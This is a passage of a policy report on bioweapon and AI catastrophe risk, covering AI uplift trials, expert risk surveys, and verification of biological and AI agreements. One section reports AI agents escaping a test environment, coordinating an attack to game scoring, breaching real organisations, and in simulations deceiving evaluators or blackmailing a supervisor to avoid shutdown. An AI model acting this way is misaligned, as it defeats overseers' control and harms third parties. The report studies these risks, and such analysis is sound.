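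The cult most likely failed because it never had a strain that could hurt anyone. Bleek thinks it would probably have failed at later stages too, because its members lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and can't easily get from a book. But he also blames careless mistakes that another group might avoid. The cult kept trying for years despite its failures, and nobody stopped it.

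In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, had done it alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence could not by itself prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, one expert with a good laboratory did more harm with biological weapons than Aum Shinrikyo, a rich cult with thousands of members.

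Neither case is a good guide to pandemics. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, and botulinum poisoning never does, so the attackers had to reach each victim themselves. Attackers using a contagious virus would not have to do this. The 1977 influenza epidemic may be a better guide, because its virus so closely resembled strains from the early 1950s that many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. It spread around the world, although it was fairly mild.

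### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

If a lack of skill stopped Aum, an AI system that could teach that skill would raise both *p* and *N*. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI could teach novices such skills (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory, without teachers. The participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

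Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

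The AI group did look slightly better on other measures. More of its members grew cells (69% against 55%), and the group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps, so even the nine who finished had not shown that they could make a dangerous virus.

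The trial's methods were strong. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the work and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) offers a partial explanation for the low success rates. The researchers, from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, studied the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. Hong's team had judged that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials chose correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and that bad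 advice from a model was often the reason others had not. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spot bad advice may also be better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes, but they only asked the models for advice and did not run a new trial with people.

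### What newer tests have found

AI helps much more with biology that people can do at a desk. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That study used models from roughly the same period as Hong's trial, so the difference between their results is probably due more to the tasks than to the models.

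Even at a desk, people get less help from an AI model than it can give. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about failed experiments. According to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and novices using AI scored 28%. Recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Novices may not know what to ask, or may lead the model to change a correct answer.

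The same article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because, by their own assessments, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria, and two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with a difficult stage of rebuilding a known virus. Neither result shows that a novice could carry out the instructions.

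Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more direct test by a developer. The American company tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus than Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Specialists at another firm, Nemesys Insights, set the marking criteria with two outside experts. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and gave no statistically significant result. Comparing a new model with those already available can also understate total risk, because the danger can grow a bit with each release even if every developer shows that its own model adds little.

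The largest test of planning had more reassuring results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) studied 527 red teams, groups that play the part of attackers, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Specialists judged the results without knowing which teams had used AI. Overall, AI's help stayed below the level of concern, and biology was the least worrying of the four areas.

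Scientists disagree about how long the skill barrier will last. In the Hindustan Times article, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to harm needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, trials of complete beginners test the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Hong's trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

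There is good evidence that AI now gives much better biological advice than it did in 2025, but very little evidence about how many more people could act on it, because no published trial has tested people using 2026 models in a laboratory. Reflection has begun such a trial.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The evidence on loss of control comes more from accidents than from trials. The most serious accident was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and get around it. Hugging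 Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. An OpenAI agent had entered the Australian health portal in June. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions simulations in which models tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail a fictional supervisor who was about to shut them down. These simulations are weaker evidence because the researchers built situations that encouraged misbehaviour.

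In the real breaches, two of the world's leading developers failed to contain their own systems, and in the largest case hundreds of agents worked together on something nobody had authorised. The agents did this in pursuit of a score, without needing any malice, which is roughly how people who worry about superintelligence expect trouble to start. It is hard to say how often such breaches happen, because the public knows only about the incidents that companies found and disclosed, and does not know how many tests passed without trouble.

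The breaches don't show that AI could cause human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three possible endings (extinction and the permanent loss of civilisation or human agency) from an AI system's ability, its influence over the world and the failure of human controls. The July attack is an example of failed controls. To cause any of those endings, a system would also have to keep operating after people tried to stop it, obtain resources and do enormous damage in the physical world.

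In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says a superintelligent system might trick a person into making a deadly virus for it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, answers that a small error in sequence, temperature or order would probably ruin the attempt. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that nobody can test the prediction. Xing's reply is a good one for today's systems, but it is less conclusive for a superintelligence, which is assumed to be better than people at this kind of work.

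### How experts rate the risk

Surveys cannot fill this gap, but they show how much informed people disagree. The best known are by AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording of one of the survey's main questions and the answers to it. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The other figures below come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (on a survey by Cybernews) and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken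 för möjlig AI-katastrof* (on a survey by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet).

| Date and people asked | Outcome they were asked about | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| December 2024, AI researchers | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
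| Late 2025, 272 AI experts | Catastrophic harm by 2030, such as over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Over 10% for 18 of 24 separate AI risks | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts | By 2100, AI causing a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
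| October 2026, 103 AI researchers | An AI catastrophe this century | Over four in ten said at least 10% | Alliancy |
| November 2026, 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Before 2050, extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future | From low to 60–80%; some thought an estimate impossible | Omni |

The wording of survey questions matters a great deal. Scher told TVW that the median researcher gives "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. The 272 experts could count a large financial loss as a catastrophe. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey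 Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions got similar answers. That is a fair answer about wording, but it doesn't fully address Dietterich's complaint if all four questions raised the idea of an existential threat.

The estimates also depend on who is asked. About 10% of those invited answered the 2024 survey, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. By contrast, people who came to a public event at Harvard about AI risk gave an average of 50.5% on a similar question before the event began.

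Some company researchers are more worried than the surveys suggest. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% without giving a date, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

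As a constant yearly risk, a 2% chance by 2100 is about 0.03% a year, and a 10% chance by 2100 is about 0.14%. Hubinger's estimate comes to at least 1% a year, and Williams's to about 33%. The estimates are for somewhat different outcomes, but differences in wording can't explain a thousandfold range. A policy based on any one of these numbers would mostly reflect which expert was chosen.

Experts agree more about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Most of the forecasters thought a global catastrophe was much less likely.

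### Who could cause which disaster

An engineered pandemic could start with very few people. A government has the money and staff to overcome the obstacles that defeated Aum, but a small group with the right training might also manage it, which would be what Bostrom calls a Type 1 vulnerability. If there are thousands of possible attackers, removing one hardly changes the total, so governments gain more from measures that lower every attacker's chance of success, such as DNA screening and cleaner air.

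Only a few developers have the resources to train the most advanced AI, so each one accounts for a large share of the risk that AI escapes human control. If five developers each had an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of their AI, the chance of at least one failure would be 4.9% per year, and persuading one developer to stop would cut it to 3.9%. The benefit would be smaller if they all relied on the same flawed methods, because they would then tend to fail together. Either way, a government that refused to restrain one leading developer could leave everyone exposed to that risk.

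Once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them, *N* grows from a handful of developers to include anyone with a few suitable chips. Most of the extra danger from today's models would come from people using the copies, since a few chips cannot do what a huge data centre can. The researchers in the 2024 survey also seem to worry more about misuse. About 70% were seriously concerned about dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

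### Results that should change minds

A better laboratory trial would settle a good part of the biological dispute. It should use 2026 models and include people with some university training. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong had, to detect a doubling of that rate with the usual 80% reliability.

If AI raised the success rate several times over, supporters of national control and gradual treaty reform would have to accept much stricter limits on models, DNA and open weights, because many more people could exploit any gap in the controls. If a trial of that size found little or no effect, it would be hard to justify monitoring whole populations to find would-be attackers. Governments would need to repeat the trial as models improved.

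People who doubt that AI could escape control should change their minds if a system kept running for weeks after its developer tried to shut it down, and obtained its own money or computing power. That would still be far from extinction, but it would demonstrate two of the steps that were missing from the July attack.

Supporters of a halt should worry less if outside evaluators with full access found that unauthorised actions became rarer over several generations of increasingly capable models, including in tests the models could not recognise as tests. Scher and colleagues list conditions for lifting a halt, but they could answer Khlaaf more fully by stating which tests, and how many years of such results, would persuade them to raise the limits.

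## Whether violations can be detected in time

Outside evaluators can test only the AI systems a company shows them, and inspectors can visit only the laboratories they know about. Verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it, therefore requires checking declared projects and finding hidden ones early enough for other governments to act before the harm is done.

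### How early is early enough

Suppose a secret project will become dangerous after *T* years, and other governments need *R* years to confirm what it is, agree on a response and stop it. Inspectors must then find it within *T* − *R* years. If they have the same chance *q* of finding it each year, their chance of finding it in time is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*T* − *R*)

Suppose the annual chance of detection, *q*, is 30% and the time needed to respond, *R*, is one year. Inspectors would then have a 99.5% chance of catching a 16-year weapons programme in time, but only about a 3% chance of catching a 13-month project in time.

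The IAEA has turned this idea into working targets. It tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. Its standard goal is to do so within a month if the material is ready to go into a bomb, within three months if it is still in spent fuel, and within a year if it needs further enrichment. Governments have not agreed on comparable numbers for viruses or AI systems.

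Even a moderate chance of discovery may deter a government that fears sanctions, but it is less likely to deter one that expects to have superintelligence before anyone can respond.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people and that the whole Soviet programme, including military laboratories, employed about 60,000.

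Satellites could photograph the buildings but could not show what people were growing inside. Western governments did get one strong clue after anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Two years later a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

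Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, revealed the larger programme when he defected to Britain in October 1989. He described the whole network, which had by then been running for about fifteen years. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts kept them out of some rooms and denied making weapons, but the visitors saw enough to conclude that Pasechnik was telling the truth.

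A Soviet team that included Alibek made a return visit to American sites that December. Alibek had believed that the United States had its own secret programme, but changed his mind after seeing the disused buildings. He moved to the United States the following year and became the most important source on Biopreparat after Pasechnik.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another and to work out rules for visiting military ones. Visits took place in all three countries in 1993 and 1994. The Russians asked to see plants owned by Pfizer, a drug company that had never agreed to give up its privacy for arms control. The three governments could not agree on visits to military sites, and the visits stopped. Western inspectors have still not been inside Russia's main military biological laboratories.

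The visits helped check the story of Pasechnik, a defector, and put pressure on Moscow, but they did not find the programme. Without him, the visitors would hardly have known where to go or what to ask.

### How inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to make sure it did. Its inspectors could enter any site without warning, take samples and documents, question staff, and fly over the country in their own helicopters. They could also use an American spy plane. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until the inspectors were satisfied.

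In August 1991 Iraq admitted only to a small programme of defensive research. That autumn inspectors visited Al Hakam, an isolated desert plant that had made anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. Iraqi officials said the plant was for civilian use and later described it as an animal feed factory. Some inspectors were suspicious, but much of the equipment could have been used to make feed.

Invoices exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme. By early 1995 the inspectors had learned from foreign suppliers and governments that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium (nutrients for growing bacteria), mostly in 1988. Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was about two centuries' supply. Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995 it admitted having made biological agents at Al Hakam. In August Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes,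 fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors can uncover a biological weapons programme that a government is trying to hide. But it took them four years, with powers that no undefeated country has ever granted. Their success also depended on Iraq having bought its supplies from foreign companies that kept records. They could not prove that nothing was left, and doubts persisted until the invasion of 2003.

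### What the chemical and nuclear inspectors miss

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons and the factories that handle certain listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare these declarations with what they find. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. In a November 2026 speech, Britain called the treaty one of the great achievements of disarmament (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

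The problem is undeclared weapons. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Six months later somebody used Novichok, a Russian-developed nerve agent, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blames Russian operatives for that attack and for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent in 2020, according to the same speech. Russia denies both accusations.

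Syria joined the convention in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and handed them over for destruction, but it had not declared everything. Inspectors repeatedly found gaps in its account, and its air force used sarin again in 2017. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and officials are still dealing with what it left behind. They destroyed 42 munitions in August 2026, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

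Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever used this right, partly because the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

Nuclear inspectors have also missed secret programmes. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear complex, and checked the material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile Iraqi scientists were working on a secret enrichment programme, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War exposed this, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take swabs for traces of uranium, but only in states that accept it. An Iranian opposition group in exile, not the IAEA, publicly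 revealed the secret enrichment site at Natanz in 2002.

Both organisations are therefore good at checking what a government has declared but much weaker at finding what it has hidden. To find hidden activity, they have mostly needed defectors, dissidents or foreign intelligence services. Declarations still help, because once a government has listed its sites, any undeclared site is a violation that the government cannot call a misunderstanding.

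The BWC lacks even a good set of declarations. Guthrie (2025) counted 113 yearly reports for 2024, the highest number so far, though the treaty now has 189 parties. He adds that most people involved think the reports contain too little detail to show whether a country is complying. Governments can also leave things out. The Washington Times (2025) described an American report alleging that China had failed to list two military biological laboratories, in Beijing and Lingbao, but no inspector can go to either city to check.

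### Why legitimate and forbidden biology look alike

A vaccine maker may have to grow large amounts of a dangerous microbe, and a defence laboratory may need an actual sample of one to test a gas mask. Both use tanks, freezers, filters and sealed rooms that would also suit a weapons programme. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists now believe this makes true verification impossible.

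Nuclear inspectors can track quantities of material. If 100 kilograms of uranium enter a plant and 92 come out, the operator must explain the other 8. This doesn't work for microbes, because they multiply. A scientist could take a trace of a pathogen from a freezer and grow a new stock, and the original would look untouched.

Inspectors have to look for facilities and supplies that do not fit their stated purpose. In Iraq these were a feed factory in the remote desert and far more growth medium than the country's hospitals could use. Another sign might be a vaccine plant that sells no vaccine. None of these is proof by itself, but an innocent laboratory can usually clear up such questions in an afternoon by showing its order books or letting inspectors talk to the technicians. Keeping a false story consistent across hundreds of employees and years of paperwork is harder than specialists who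 call verification impossible assume.

This argument is weaker for engineered pathogens. Because anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, an army that wants to use it needs large amounts, which require factories, imports and a large staff to produce. A programme to engineer a contagious virus might need only a few scientists in one laboratory and would leave hardly any of the traces that exposed Iraq's programme. The successes of the 1990s are therefore weak evidence that State A could find such a project in State B without an informant.

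### The American proposal to use AI

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the verification protocol in 2001 and had mostly avoided the subject since. Fluegel reports that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant".

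The government has given few details. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a detailed account by a writer who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years. The United States submitted no paper on it to the BWC working group that December. It held a lunchtime event in Geneva instead, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed ways in which AI might help:

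- collecting information for the yearly reports and filling in the forms;
- flagging research that looks dangerous;
- monitoring the supply of relevant materials, and screening DNA orders;
- detecting an attack early and working out who was behind it.

DiNanno also said that AI might support verification in the future, but he did not explain how, and he did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end. The first question on the flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" A follow-up event in February 2026 included speakers from industry, according to UNODA's programme. In August American diplomats queried the words "legally binding" in the working group's text on verification, which is odd given that their government says it wants to enforce the treaty. CBW Events reported that by the end of the August session delegates had agreed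 on nearly everything a future group on verification might discuss, so there may soon be a place to examine the proposal properly.

Experts have responded politely to the intention but doubt the system. NTI welcomed President Trump's attention to biological weapons as timely and called the use of advanced technology a promising step. CBW Events thought the December event left many points unresolved but noted the main speaker's seniority. Fluegel writes that nobody he knows of expects AI alone to fill the gap in the treaty. He advises diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and to offer Trump projects that would also export American technology. The Trench considers that the speech and the event together contained no real concept of verification.

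An AI system could probably do some of this work well. It could compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, patents, job advertisements and customs records, and might have detected Iraq's purchases of growth medium within days if someone had given it the invoices. But someone would still have to obtain the invoices, and a government that is hiding a laboratory will not give its records to a foreign AI system.

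Such a system would also raise many false alarms. Suppose it examined 10,000 laboratories, of which five were breaking the rules. If it flagged 95% of the violators and 2% of the rest, it would produce about 205 warnings, of which about 200 would be false. The warnings would still greatly help an inspectorate, which could visit 205 laboratories much more easily than 10,000. Without inspectors, however, a government could dismiss any warning as a false alarm.

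States would also have to accept the system's results. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, asked four experts from India, Canada, Russia and the United States what BWC verification means, and their answers differed. The Russian expert, Anastasia Malygina, defined it as methods and procedures that the parties have agreed on by consensus. By her definition, software that one government designed and trained would not count as verification until all the others accepted it.

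### How to check an agreement on AI

The best survey of methods for AI is by Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assume that the cheat is a government with plenty of money and a skilled intelligence service, and ask how others could find its chips, check that those chips are not training a forbidden system, and test a foreign model while being sure that it is the real one. Their main methods are at very different stages:

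| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave | Usable now, if the host lets them in |
| Tracking new chips | Officials follow chips from the few factories that make them to their buyers | Possible now, but smugglers can evade it |
| Location signals | Chips answer messages from servers whose positions are known | Needs chips that resist tampering |
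| Records of chip use | Operators log every job, and inspectors run a sample again to check the log | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Limits on connections | Small groups of chips can answer users but cannot exchange data fast enough to train together | Needs small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors on site |
| A guard processor | A sealed device beside each chip checks what the chip is doing | In 2024, up to two years from a tested design |
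| Secure model tests | A protected part of the chip runs only code that both sides have approved | Basic versions nearly ready, but perhaps not safe from a state's hackers |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff tell inspectors or foreign officials what they know | Usable now |

Location signals work because data cannot travel faster than light. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and if someone extracts the key, another machine in an approved country can answer instead. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed location software that customers could choose whether to install.

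Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so no single site needs to be large. The chip supply chain is narrow. Officials could begin with an inventory of existing chips and then record each new one as it left the factory. This gets harder the longer they wait, because somebody might hide any chip sold before the inventory.

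Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Power use gives some indication, since training and answering users' questions tend to load the chips differently, but an operator could probably disguise one as the other. Rerunning a sample of jobs would be more reliable, but each side would have to hand over code and data that it would rather keep secret.

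Scher and Thiergart concede that most of these methods need years of research, but they think physical access can often replace the missing technology. If a chip cannot report its own location, for example, an inspector can check it in person. Mauricio Baker and colleagues reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely separate layers of checks, three using technology in or beside the chips and three relying on people. They warn that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined attack. A government that wanted an agreement next year would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, spies and informants.

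Insiders may be the best source of evidence. A big AI training project needs many engineers, and they know what they are building. As the 1990s showed, one well-placed person can reveal a great deal, and an AI researcher who feared for humanity would have a strong motive to talk. But the warning could come too late. Pasechnik had worked in the Soviet bioweapons programme for well over a decade before he left, and a training run may be over in a month or two.

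### What a few hundred chips can do

Suppose each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. This is about what an H100 achieves at half its top speed in a fast, low-precision form of arithmetic. Sixteen chips together perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a training run of 10^22 FLOP takes

10^22 / (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds ≈ 7.2 days

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about two years. There are about 2.6 million seconds in 30 days, so finishing the larger run in that time requires

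10^24 / (10^15 × 2.6 million) ≈ 390 chips

The next table adds two larger runs. It assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included.

| Training run | Time allowed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 1 week | 16 | 22 kilowatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 16 | 22 kilowatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 30 days | 390 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 90 days | 13,000 | 18 megawatts |
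| 10^27 FLOP | 90 days | 130,000 | 180 megawatts |

A site with 130,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city and gives off heat that satellites can detect. The 390 chips would fill about a dozen racks in one large room and use about as much power as 400 American homes, which is less than many factories, hospitals and universities use. They would cost about $12 million at the 2025 price, and smugglers probably took more than 300 times as many into China in 2024. Intelligence officers might learn of the purchase, but they would be unlikely to spot the building.

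Even so, 390 chips can train a capable model. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised American officials in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The 390 chips could do that much computation in four months. Developers using more precise but slower arithmetic might need two or three times as many chips, which would not make the site much easier to find.

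A cheat could also hide a forbidden run in a declared data centre. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours, or 0.03% of the 876 million available each year at a site with 100,000 chips. To detect it, inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the site's chip time, and ordinary breakdowns waste far more time than the run would use. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they would be looking for about 3% of the chip-hours, which is much more realistic to detect.

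Limits on connections between chips have the same problem. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips that are tightly linked to one another but only loosely to the outside. One such group would need about 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the method works very well for large runs, but it would need only three months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher's later proposal to ban training above 10^24 FLOP would therefore need smaller groups or closer supervision. This lower limit leaves more margin for safety but is much harder to verify.

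Some activities leave no trace in the chips. A researcher can work out a better training method on paper, and a company can copy a finished model onto a few disks before inspectors arrive. A state that secretly kept a copy could go on using it, and perhaps improve it with a little more training. Only an insider would be likely to reveal the research or the hidden copy.

### Comparing the two fields

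| | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Signs visible from outside | Few for a small laboratory; purchases and large buildings for mass production | Construction, heat and power use for the largest sites; almost none for a few hundred chips |
| Intrusion needed | Visits, samples, records and interviews, often in private companies or defence laboratories | Counting chips is fairly simple; checking their use needs constant monitoring, and sometimes access to code |
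| Warning time | Years for a large state programme; perhaps none for a small group | Months or years while a big site is built; weeks for a hidden run |
| Hardest thing to find | A small stock of a contagious virus | A copied model or a better training method |
| Secrets at risk | Drug companies' processes; weaknesses in a country's defences | Model weights, training methods, customers' data and military uses |

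Compliance is easier to verify for the most advanced AI than for biology. The leading AI developers need tens of thousands of chips that come from a few factories, and inspectors can start counting these chips with existing methods. Biology has no equivalent, an expensive item that every dangerous project needs and few harmless ones do. But even for AI, the warning may be short. In 2024 the company xAI said it had installed 100,000 chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days, and negotiating the terms of an inspection can easily take longer than that.

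Governments have good reason to worry about what inspectors might learn. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Chemical weapons inspectors address such fears through "managed access", which lets the host cover papers, switch off screens or limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, as long as it resolves the concern that prompted the inspection in some other way. The same approach would protect most of a drug company's secrets during an inspection.

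A leak from an AI company could do more damage than one from a vaccine maker. A stolen vaccine recipe costs its owner money, but anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, so an inspector who helped a thief would have spread the system the agreement was meant to contain. Inspectors who only count chips don't need access to the weights. If they also have to check what the chips are doing, a guard processor could examine the data and report only whether the rules had been kept. Each government would have to be sure the other had not built a hidden way to steal data into the device, so engineers from both countries would probably have to design it together and take apart randomly chosen samples.

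## Whether states will join, comply and stay

Even perfect inspections could only reveal violations of an agreement; governments must also want to join it, comply with it, and stay in it when it becomes inconvenient. The paper *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* treats these as separate enforcement problems, because no authority above states can make a treaty work.

### How fear of losing control changes the choice

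Suppose States A and B are equally close to building superintelligence. Each can race, or pause until its system is as safe as possible. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, offer a model of this choice. Let a safe win be worth 100 points and a safe loss nothing. If both states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but in one version of the model a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. A winner that raced also has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which costs both states *C* points. Racing alone is therefore worth

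0.82 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × *C*)

If *C* is 100, this comes to 57 points. The model's formulas give these results, with A's points first:

| *C* = 100 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | 6, 57 |
| **A races** | 57, 6 | 28, 28 |

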